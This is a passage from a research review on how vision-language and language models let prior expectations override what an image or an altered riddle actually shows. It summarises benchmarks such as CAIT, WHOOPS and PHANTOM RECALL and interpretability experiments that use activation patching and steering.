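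*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models usually detect the oddity in such pictures but reject it in their answers. One example is a CDH-Bench picture of a chair floating in mid-air. In about seven of eight sampled answers, the model placed the chair on the floor and invented details to match, such as its legs resting on the rug. In the rest, it correctly reported that the legs touched nothing.

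Across the altered pictures, the chance of at least one right answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. That is weak evidence of perception, because random guessing among four options would give at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time. Stronger evidence is that Qwen3-VL-8B made far fewer errors when the team asked it to describe the relevant detail before answering.

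### Reversed actions

Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, built CAIT, a benchmark of 400 scenes that are odd only in who is doing what to whom, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. For each scene, a model chooses between two captions that differ only in which party performs the action, such as "a zookeeper bottle-feeding a bear cub" and "a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper". The picture always shows the odd version.

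Five people averaged 94.8% and took under four seconds per picture. Among the commercial models, Grok 4.3 scored 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.3% and GPT-5.4 80.5%. Eight open models that answered directly scored between 32.8% and 47.5%. Most of these scores are clearly below the 50% expected from random guessing, although the researchers describe them as chance level. A model that recognised only a rabbit, a tiger and a chase would have no visual reason to prefer either caption, so the low scores suggest that the models relied on prior expectations about what usually happens.

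Some of these models had the evidence they needed to choose the right caption. The researchers had each model describe the picture in its own words, then gave only the description and the two captions to a commercial model, which chose between them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 38.0% when it chose a caption itself, but the commercial model chose correctly from Qwen's descriptions 76.2% of the time, so those descriptions must often have included the reversed action. The commercial model chose correctly from Gemma-3-4B's descriptions only 54.1% of the time, little better than guessing, so Gemma may have missed the action or described the usual one instead.

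Reasoning also helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, raising its accuracy to 64.3%, but hardly changed LLaVA-NeXT's. It also introduced new kinds of error. Gemma-3-12B rejected the correct caption, in which a toy mouse swats a cat, reasoning that a toy can't do that. InternVL-3.5 reasoned correctly that a girl was guiding her father's bicycle, but then gave the letter of the other caption.

CAIT has no normal pictures, so a model that always chose the more unusual caption would score 100% without using the pictures at all. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reached 75.0% with one prompt that told it to consider that the scene might be uncommon, and fine-tuning on 60% of the scenes raised two Qwen2.5-VL models by 15 and 18 points on the rest. Both results may reflect better use of the pictures or just a greater tendency to pick the unusual caption. Some scenes are also debatable. In one, a boy and his mother run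 hand in hand with the boy slightly ahead, and the caption marked correct describes the boy as guiding his parent.

### Crops, enlargements and a second picture

A closer view might help a model that overlooks an odd detail. Sun and colleagues tested this with PriVE-Bench (July 2026). Its 1,469 altered items cover missing parts of objects, counts, fashion logos, common objects such as basketballs, and brain scans. In the scans, the researchers replaced a tumour's pixels with those from another type of MRI scan of the same patient, so the tumour no longer matched the surrounding tissue.

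The companion test, PriVE-Tools, keeps the questions the same and changes only the images given to the model. A crop shows only the relevant region, while a zoom panel shows the full picture with an enlargement of that region. In a third condition, the model receives the normal and altered pictures together, without being told which is which, and has to compare them. The table shows results for the two commercial models and the largest model from each open family, averaged over the five areas. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

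| Model | Altered picture alone | With normal picture | With crop | With zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

These conditions favour the tools, because the researchers already knew where the altered detail was. A model working alone would have to find it first. But the researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

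Crops and zoom panels sometimes reduced usual answers without an equal gain in accuracy. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer 2.8 points less often, but its accuracy also fell because unclear or off-target answers rose by 8.5 points. On the brain scans, zoom panels cut usual answers by an average of 10.5 points across eight models but raised accuracy by only 5.3, and a rise in unclear answers accounted for the difference. The models averaged only 53.4% accuracy on the unaltered scans, so many of their errors on brain scans probably come from a lack of skill at reading MRI.

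The second picture helped most with common objects and counts, where average accuracy rose by 12.6 and 12.1 points. It lowered accuracy on missing parts by 17.4 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the complete object may strengthen the expectation that the part is there. The comparison may also be harder, since the model must track which picture lacks the part.

Neither closer views nor outlines solved the counting problem. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the normal pictures but only 15.1% of the altered ones. Across the eight models, zoom panels lowered average accuracy on altered counts by 3.1 points, and outlines drawn around the parts to be counted lowered it by 4.7. The two commercial models gained just 0.7 points from the outlines.

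## What happens inside a model when image and expectation disagree

The tests described so far judge a model by its answers. With open models, researchers can also read the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and change them to see whether the answer changes. Vankadaru and DuTell did this with eleven open VLMs of eight designs. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, a set of generated pictures that defy common sense. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The model has to complete a statement about what is on the shoulder, and a model that relies on expectation will write "parrot".

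The researchers first gave each model the statements without the pictures. They kept a picture only if the model then preferred the expected answer, which left 391 to 425 conflicts per model. Their main measure is the margin:

margin = score of the picture's answer − score of the expected answer

A model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A positive margin means the model favours "eagle", which counts as an image win, while favouring "parrot" is a prior win. With clear pictures, the models had image wins in 64 to 82% of conflicts.

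### A rule for clarity and expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that clear pictures and weak priors both favour the picture's answer comes from fitting this rule to each model:

log-odds of an image win = a × log(clarity) − b × (prior strength) + c

For blurred pictures, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the blur radius in pixels. A sharp picture has a clarity of 1, so its log clarity is 0. Prior strength is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the picture, compared with a typical conflict. Each unit of prior strength multiplies the odds of the expected answer by about 2.7.

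LLaVA-1.5, an older open model with 7 billion weights, has a = 0.31 and b = 0.22. It had image wins in 73.4% of conflicts with sharp pictures, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.015. As an illustration, take that figure as c for a conflict of typical prior strength, and blur the picture by 5 pixels at the size the model receives, 336 pixels across. Clarity falls to 1/26, whose logarithm is −3.26:

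log-odds = 0.31 × (−3.26) + 1.015 ≈ 0

The rule therefore predicts about a 50% chance of an image win, and the observed share was 54.9%. The rule is less accurate at other blur levels, where it overestimates the harm from light blur and underestimates the harm from heavy blur. For a blur of 2 pixels, it predicts 63%, but the observed share was 70.5%. For 8 pixels, it predicts 43%, but the observed share was 35.7%.

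A stronger prior also makes an image win less likely. If the picture is sharp but the prior is 3 units stronger than usual, the log-odds fall by 0.66 and the chance of an image win drops from 73% to 59%. The effects of blur and the prior add up. In the models that received blurred pictures at a fixed size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

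The rule explains only 3 to 10% of the variation in held-out cases, so it is a weak predictor for any one picture. Given one case where the model followed the image and one where it followed its prior, the rule ranks them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effect of blur also depended heavily on whether the researchers applied it before or after the picture was shrunk. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture before processing it, which removes most of the blur from a large one. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures by 8 pixels, the model's answer still followed the image in 67.9% of conflicts, compared with 35.7% when they applied the same blur after shrinking. A tester who blurs the original file could therefore wrongly conclude that clarity hardly matters.

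#### Changing the prior with a sentence

A link between strong priors and prior wins doesn't prove that the priors cause the wins, since pictures with strong priors might differ in other ways. To test this, Vankadaru and DuTell kept the picture the same and changed the prior by adding a sentence before the statement in three LLaVA-type models. When the sentence said the picture showed something unusual, LLaVA-1.5's image wins rose from 73% to 76%. When it described the expected answer as normal, they fell to 16%.

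The small gain from the warning resembles the 4 points that a similar warning added in CounterCount. The sentence stating the expected answer strengthened the prior, but this explains only part of the large loss. The stronger prior alone should have lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by about 22 points, but the score fell by 57. Stating the expected answer evidently also acts as a separate cue. This supports the suspicion that Sun and colleagues' prompts caused some errors by mentioning the usual fact.

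Vankadaru and DuTell also checked whether the priors could come from text. They counted how often the expected answer and the answer shown in the picture each followed the same few words in Dolma, a large open collection of web pages, books and other text. The ratio of the two counts correlated moderately with prior strength on WHOOPS (0.42 to 0.47 after adjusting for how common each answer is). For the colours of familiar objects, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17, well below the 0.3 criterion they had set in advance, perhaps because people seldom write that a strawberry is red. The researchers measured the prior without showing a picture, so their results can't establish whether priors come mainly from words or from pictures.

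### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell next tested which part of a picture the answer depends on. They outlined the contradicting object, such as the eagle, which typically covers about a tenth of the picture. Then they blurred the object, covered it with noise or turned it grey, and did the same to the rest of the picture.

Blurring the object lowered LLaVA-1.5's margin by 0.59, while blurring the other nine tenths of the picture left it almost unchanged. Ten of the eleven models depended more on the object than on the rest of the picture under all three kinds of edit. For the eleventh, Gemma-3, the difference was unclear when the researchers turned the object grey.

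The reverse experiment gave an even larger effect. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, LLaVA-1.5 had image wins in 37.7% of the conflicts for which the researchers had an outline of the object. Sharpening only the object added 35.2 percentage points. Sharpening everything except the object added 23.8 points, and sharpening an area of the same size elsewhere added 5.5. Across the nine models tested, sharpening the object added 10 to 35 points.

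None of this helped with pictures that were already clear. The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would make the models follow the image more often, but it did not in any of the nine. In eight of them, cropping the picture to the object lost more right answers than it gained. Similarly, crops did poorly in the open models that Sun and colleagues tested, and in CounterCount, blurring everything but the parts to be counted helped only a little.

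Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that evidence from the object already influences the answer when the picture is clear, so improving the picture adds nothing. But their edits also make pictures look less natural, and the harm from that could hide a small benefit.

### Tracing the evidence to the answer

The language model in a VLM processes its input through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5). In each layer, every token's position has a list of numbers. Information about the eagle starts at the image token positions and must reach the last position, where the model produces its answer.

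To find out where this happens, Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the normal picture and replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a run on a grey copy. If this lowered the margin as much as showing the grey picture did, the colour evidence must have been at the positions and layers they replaced. The table gives the share of the grey picture's effect that patching reproduced in LLaVA-1.5.

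| Layers replaced | At the image positions | At the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 9–12 | 99% | 1% |
| 13–16 | 92% | 11% |
| 17–20 | 79% | 32% |
| 21–24 | 45% | 71% |
| 25–28 | 18% | 88% |
| 29–32 | 7% | 98% |

The two columns have to cross somewhere, since all the evidence begins in the image and the answer comes from the last position, but the depth at which they cross is informative. In the eleven models, they crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, earliest in Llama-3.2 and latest in Fuyu. This depth depends partly on the method. With a blurred copy instead of the grey one, the columns crossed up to 9 percentage points earlier.

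The crossing came at about the same depth whether the image or the prior won the conflict, and it hardly moved when the two agreed. So there is no sign of a special stage for handling contradictions. A model that wrongly answers "parrot" seems to process the picture by the same route as one that correctly answers "eagle".

#### Disabling and amplifying attention heads

Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each model, Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads that contributed most, at the last position, to the answer the picture supports. In Fuyu, which has 2,304 heads, that is less than 1% of them. They chose the heads using half of the conflicts and tested them on the other half.

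The researchers disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output. In seven of the eight designs, disabling all 20 chosen heads turned 4 to 25% of image wins into prior wins. In LLaVA-1.5 it turned 10.5%, compared with at most 1.4% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The chosen heads therefore carry some of the evidence, but most image wins remained without them. This way of choosing heads failed in Gemma-3, although a different ranking found heads with a clearer effect.

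If weak heads caused prior override, strengthening them should fix it. The researchers tripled how far each head's output departed from its average, which turned 12 to 33% of prior wins into image wins. In LLaVA-1.5, this corrected 8 of 57 prior wins but spoiled 3 of 143 image wins. On ViLP, a second collection of pictures that defy expectations, it corrected 13 answers and spoiled 11. In four of nine models, strengthening the chosen heads worked no better on ViLP than strengthening the best of five random sets.

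Corrections also failed on ordinary photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell tested the three LLaVA-type models on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that have opposite answers. They shifted the models' internal numbers along a direction derived from the text-only answer, the one a model gives without seeing the photograph. This raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points when the photograph contradicted the text-only answer. It lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points when the two agreed, and overall accuracy fell slightly. On NaturalBench, the text-only answer mostly reflected a habit of answering yes or no and drew on little knowledge, which may be why methods developed on eagles and parrots did not work.

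The failures should be taken seriously because the researchers wrote down 19 tests before running them. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and three could not be completed.

### Three commercial models

Companies don't release the internal numbers of their best models, so Vankadaru and DuTell could test only the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They kept reasoning short and asked each model to complete the WHOOPS statements with a single word. Of the replies that matched one of the two answers, the table shows the share that matched the image.

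| Model | Clear picture | Strong blur | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

These models gave the expected answer far less often than the open ones. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which excluded the 10 to 12% of replies to clear pictures that matched neither answer. WHOOPS has also been public since 2023, so some of its pictures may be in the training data.

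Clarity mattered for all three models. The effect of the prior was evident only for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the test of the prior's effect was weak because Vankadaru and DuTell had to use prior strengths from the open models and had few cases in which the prior won.

The high scores are consistent with the poor results on altered animals, such as Claude Sonnet 5's 47.5% on CounterCount. A model can tell an eagle from a parrot by recognising one object, but to notice a fifth leg it has to count parts that all look alike.

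### Asking about this strawberry or most strawberries

Some of the conflicts that Vankadaru and DuTell collected come from Visual CounterFact, a set of pictures in which colour or size contradicts common knowledge. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built it for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected pictures of objects with a well-known colour on a white background and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading, which produced blue strawberries, for example. To alter size, they pasted two objects side by side at the wrong relative size, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. The set has 575 altered colour pictures and 877 altered size pictures.

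The team asked three open models about the colour of the object in each altered picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and the usual colour of such objects ("What color are most strawberries?"). The models answered the first kind of question correctly for 82 to 84% of the altered colours, and most of their errors were over shades, such as gold versus orange. On the second kind, they scored 84 to 87% with normal pictures but only 38 to 47% with altered ones, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

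So the more common failure on these pictures is the opposite of prior override. Vankadaru and DuTell's results fit this. Seven of their models followed the image in 96 to 98% of the colour conflicts from Visual CounterFact, but in only 24 to 76% of those from ViLP. A large blue object on a white background is close to the clearest visual evidence possible.

#### Steering

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the two kinds of question to control which source a model relies on. They recorded the model's internal numbers at the last position for each kind, subtracted the "most" numbers from the "this" numbers, and averaged the difference over the dataset. Adding this average to the model's internal numbers in a few middle or late layers, a method called steering, pushes the model towards the picture, while subtracting it pushes the model towards general knowledge.

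On average, steering changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual fact to what the picture showed. Steering the other way changed only 46 to 57% of colour answers.

These success rates cover only inputs that the model had got wrong before steering, so they don't count correct answers that steering would make wrong. The steering direction also comes from a difference between two questions, so steering may change which question the model answers without making it better at noticing a contradiction. A user who asks about "this strawberry" has already specified which question to answer.

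#### Heads that supply the usual answer

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind such a switch. They showed the recoloured pictures to five open models from three families and asked either what colour the object was "here" or what colour it was "usually". They counted only examples where the model answered both questions correctly, for instance by saying that the strawberry here was "blue" and that strawberries are usually "red".

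Lietzow and colleagues copied the output of single heads between the two runs and found that 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Disabling the heads that helped the model switch changed 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the "here" answers. The team concludes that models follow the picture by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge.

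This is good evidence about how a model switches to general knowledge when the user asks for it. It's much weaker evidence about prior override, where a model gives the usual answer to a question about the picture. The heads may carry the instruction in the word "usually", in which case disabling them makes the model ignore that word. The team acknowledges that its comparison may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts. The team also kept only examples with two correct answers, which excludes the cases where a model shown a blue strawberry calls it red without being asked for the usual color.

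Disabling the heads found by holding the question constant and varying the picture changed up to 40.6% of answers about the picture. That is still below the 68 to 96%, but it makes the contrast smaller. Results on WHOOPS pictures were in the same direction as the main result, but they came from only 17 to 33 examples per model.

A direct test would be to disable the same heads in a model that calls a blue banana yellow when asked about "this banana", and see whether it then answers "blue". If it did, the spontaneous error and the requested switch would share a mechanism.

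### Evidence that is present but unused

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied spontaneous errors on Visual CounterFact in ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked whether a model that labels a blue banana yellow has failed to detect the blue.

Researchers compared each model's internal numbers for a blue banana with those for a normal yellow one. If a model answered wrongly because it had missed the colour, the two sets should be more alike for wrong answers than for right ones. In eight of the ten models, the average difference for wrong answers was within about 10% of that for right answers. Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from early layers almost equally well whether the model answered rightly or wrongly.

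The first comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because turning a banana blue changes every pixel of the fruit, and some trace of the change will persist inside the model whether or not the model can use it. The classifiers are better evidence, but like the one that detected the fifth leg, they don't show that the model uses the signal.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that three vision-language models encode the correct answer in their middle layers, but that replacing the activations there with those from an example with a different correct answer almost never changed the model's answer. The replacement changed none of 50 answers in a LLaVA model, none of 44 in a Qwen model and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Information that researchers can read from a model's layers may therefore play no part in its answer.

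Those experiments replaced the numbers at only a few positions, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found is too few for pictures. Replacing only the last token's numbers in their models changed 0 to 1% of answers. When they replaced the numbers at every position with those from the yellow banana, 60 to 84% of answers switched from the picture's colour to the usual one, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. But this experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, which is easier than the reverse. Steering towards the picture raised the share of right answers by at most 3.8 points, and some settings made the models worse.

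### Failing to see, failing to use, or weighing the cues

For colours and single objects in clear pictures, the models' internal numbers contain the evidence and the same models usually report it, so a failure to see explains few of the errors. This is less true of counting, since some of the models that miscounted legs were also poor at counting plain shapes, and of blurred pictures, where restoring the object brings back many right answers.

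That leaves two explanations, which researchers often present as rivals. In one, the model detects the eagle, but some faulty step overrides that detection. In the other, the model combines the evidence for the eagle with its prior expectation, as Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes the expectation outweighs the evidence.

Psychologists had a similar debate about human perception. They first described conflicts between the senses as one sense dominating another, as when a voice seems to come from a ventriloquist's dummy. Later experimenters degraded one sense at a time and found that people weight each cue by its reliability. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, applied this idea to VLMs. They gave four open models a picture and a passage that disagreed, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a text describing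 it as grey. Then they blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages at random.

For each example, they measured how strongly the model favoured one answer with the text alone, with the picture alone and with neither. They used these measurements to predict its preference when it had both:

preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (picture weight × picture evidence) + prior

Suppose the text favours "grey" by 4 and the picture favours "blue" by 3, and the model weights the text by 0.5 and the picture by 0.6, with no prior preference for either answer. The weighted evidence is 2.0 for "grey" and 1.8 for "blue", so the model answers "grey" by a margin of 0.2. It follows the text despite giving the picture more weight, because the text supplied stronger evidence.

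The rule explained 69 to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences on combinations of blur and garbled text that Barua and colleagues had not used to fit it. A rule in which the model follows the more confident source explained 45 to 61%, so the models blend their sources instead of picking one. The blending is not ideal, since a rule that gave both kinds of evidence full weight explained only 48 to 72%.

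This is a far better fit than Vankadaru and DuTell's 3 to 10%, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Barua and colleagues measured the evidence separately for every picture and predicted how strong a preference was. Vankadaru and DuTell predicted which of two answers came out ahead, using only the blur or noise level, which doesn't distinguish an obvious eagle from a barely visible one. Barua and colleagues could also remove either the picture or the passage that conflicted with it, whereas nobody can remove a model's memory to measure the picture on its own.

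The weighing account explains the direction of the effects, but it does not justify the errors on clear pictures. Without the picture, the three LLaVA-type models assigned the expected answer odds of roughly 114 to 1 in a typical conflict. A sharp picture of an eagle should easily outweigh those odds, yet the open models still gave the expected answer in 18 to 36% of conflicts.

The models are more likely to be giving some clear pictures too little weight than giving their priors too much. If a picture added a fixed amount of evidence, each one-unit increase in the prior would shift the preference with the picture one unit towards the expected answer. In Vankadaru and DuTell's models, it shifted by 0.57 to 0.88 units. The models therefore already discount their priors somewhat when they have a picture, though errors in measuring the prior would also lower this figure.

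It remains unexplained why this happens with those pictures and not others. Vankadaru and DuTell tried to measure the evidence in each picture with CLIP, the model that supplies the image encoder in their three LLaVA-type models. CLIP scored how well the outlined object matched each of the two answers. When the pictures were sharp, the correct answer scored higher in 81% of conflicts. But the rule predicted held-out cases worse with CLIP's scores than with the blur and noise levels alone.

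## Familiar riddles with the trick removed

When a model gets a picture wrong, poor vision may be part of the reason. Riddles avoid this problem because the model receives the exact text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to familiar riddles with the trick removed.

In the main example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The riddle asks how this is possible, and the traditional answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The answer then requires only arithmetic, because Monday is three days after Friday.

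The team at Princeton University collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed some of the words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. Nine models answered all 60 questions, original and altered, ten times each, for 5,400 answers. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers and agreed closely with a person who graded 240 of them. The team also tested 100 adults, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit.

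### Opposite results for models and people

The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). Averaged over both kinds, the scores were almost the same (67.9% for models and 65.8% for people), so the difference would not show in an overall score.

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it had a trick. When people got a real riddle wrong, they had usually made the opposite mistake and taken it literally (57.6% of errors).

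The comparison on real riddles is unfair to people because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles that were probably in their training data. The altered riddles make a fairer comparison, since they were new to both people and models.

### Reciting the original

To test how well the models knew the real riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it word for word. All nine models could finish a well-known riddle whose answer is "an echo", but some riddles were unknown to every model. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model recited almost perfectly, together with its accuracy.

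| Model | Riddles recited | Correct, real riddles | Correct, altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
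| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the original ones, but a more capable model might be better at both memorising and solving riddles. The results for individual riddles are stronger evidence. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version. General ability can't explain this, since it should help with both versions.

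The effect is moderate. A one-standard-deviation increase in how closely a model's recitation matched the original multiplied the odds of solving the real riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered one by 0.76. From the average scores, that would raise accuracy on a real riddle from 84.9% to about 89% and lower it on an altered one from 50.7% to about 44%.

A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many altered ones. The paper does not explain this exception. It reports that no model used a thinking mode, but the researchers switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini's default settings included hidden reasoning, that could explain part of its lead.

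### Altered riddles that still allow a trick

Some altered riddles can still have an inventive answer. For example, a cowboy could ride into town on a horse named Sunday and leave on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per question, but after reading the responses they also accepted other answers that solved the problem logically. The scores above use this more generous rule. Models did worse on altered riddles under both rules.

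The generous rule seems to have made few inventive answers acceptable. Of the models' answers to altered riddles, 49.7% involved a trick. Overall, 49.3% of answers were wrong, and 90.8% of the wrong answers involved a trick, or about 45% of all answers. So only about 5% of all answers were both inventive and acceptable.

A more serious objection is that the questions invite the reader to look for a trick. Someone who asks "How is that possible?" normally means to pose a puzzle, and nearly every text that begins like a famous riddle is that riddle. A user who types a slightly different version may have misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. People who saw the same odd questions usually gave the plain answer, which supports this reply.

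The prompt asked for one definitive answer, which may have worsened the results by discouraging models from saying that the question contains no puzzle, or from giving the plain answer and mentioning the riddle it resembles. The set of riddles is also small, and ten answers to the same riddle are not independent tests. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 on altered riddles runs from about 20% to 43%.

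The study does not report how many wrong answers repeated the original riddle's answer exactly. Some may have been tricks the model invented to fit. A model could therefore fail because it remembers a particular answer, or because it expects anything that looks like a riddle to have a trick. The recitation results are evidence for the first cause but do not rule out the second.

### Classic puzzles with new conditions

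*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, written to have different answers from the originals. In one classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and walk along the edges. The chance that at least two collide is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all three go the same way. In the variant, all three ants pick clockwise, so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

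In one of these answers, the model wrote that it was interpreting "the clockwise direction" as "a direction", and then solved the original puzzle. This correction is somewhat reasonable, because the variant's phrase "randomly pick the clockwise direction" looks like a typing error.

Another riddle asks which of three rooms is safest. The answer is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When a variant changed three years to three days, one model still chose the room with the lions and falsely claimed that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

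The researchers report nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best of the six commercial models with 59.7%, and GPT-4o did worst with 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The open models' accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points with a longer prompt that told them to check their answers and not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions.

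These scores partly measure agreement with the puzzle writers. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The traditional answer, that the river is frozen, no longer fits the weather. The official answer is that the dog is bald, which is itself a trick. The graders marked any answer with a different meaning wrong, even a plausible one. *PHANTOM RECALL* is therefore good evidence that models repeat old solutions, but its percentages don't show exactly how often.

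### A family question with different numbers

If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. In general, the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in this question, leaving its structure and difficulty the same.

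Accuracy still varied greatly. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. GPT-4o averaged 58.9% and Claude 3 Opus 50.7%, while most of the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged below 40%.

The researchers asked simpler questions about the same family to check whether the models lacked a basic skill. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original. Models that failed the original did well on all three, and changing the numbers no longer affected their accuracy much. These models could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but did not reliably combine these steps.

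This is weaker evidence of prior override than the riddles, because the question had no famous answer that the models might have repeated, and the experiment does not identify the rule they followed instead. The experiment does show that a correct answer to one version of a question is poor evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

Once such a question is public, models can recite the answer, which can hide the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues published this one in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. That model was right almost every time, including when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on an unpublished version that mentioned both. The team suspects contamination, meaning that the published question was in the training data.

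They tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original question. Its accuracy rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with most of the numbers, but it still did poorly on the version with both names. Contamination can therefore produce the pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this doesn't prove that it did so there.

### What thinking mode changes

Models that reason before answering do better on the family questions, but many remain unstable. Nezhurina and colleagues tested such models on a version about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and OpenAI's o1-mini 52.9%, and R1's accuracy depended heavily on the numbers in the question. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, though it scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% over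 three versions and varied little, though contamination of their training data may have helped them.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared "thinking" and "non-thinking" models from three companies. The table shows their accuracy on the 149 variants and, for each pair, how many variants only one model solved.

| Thinking model | Correct | Other model | Correct | Solved only by thinking model | Solved only by other model |
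|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

Each pair consists of two different models, so the gains can't be credited to thinking alone. Even the thinking models got at least 40% of the variants wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that changing one phrase in an elementary school problem could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

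Reasoning can fail when a model mistakes a question for a familiar puzzle. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes simple counting questions worded like famous paradoxes. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on these questions as they reasoned for longer. The models typically began by noting that the question resembled a known problem, such as the birthday paradox.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) measured how much step-by-step reasoning helps models answer questions about the effects of policies that researchers had already studied. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 4.8 when the answer was counter-intuitive, compared with 17.3 when it was not. A model that was right half the time without reasoning would then be right about 83% of the time on counter-intuitive questions and about 95% of the time on the others.

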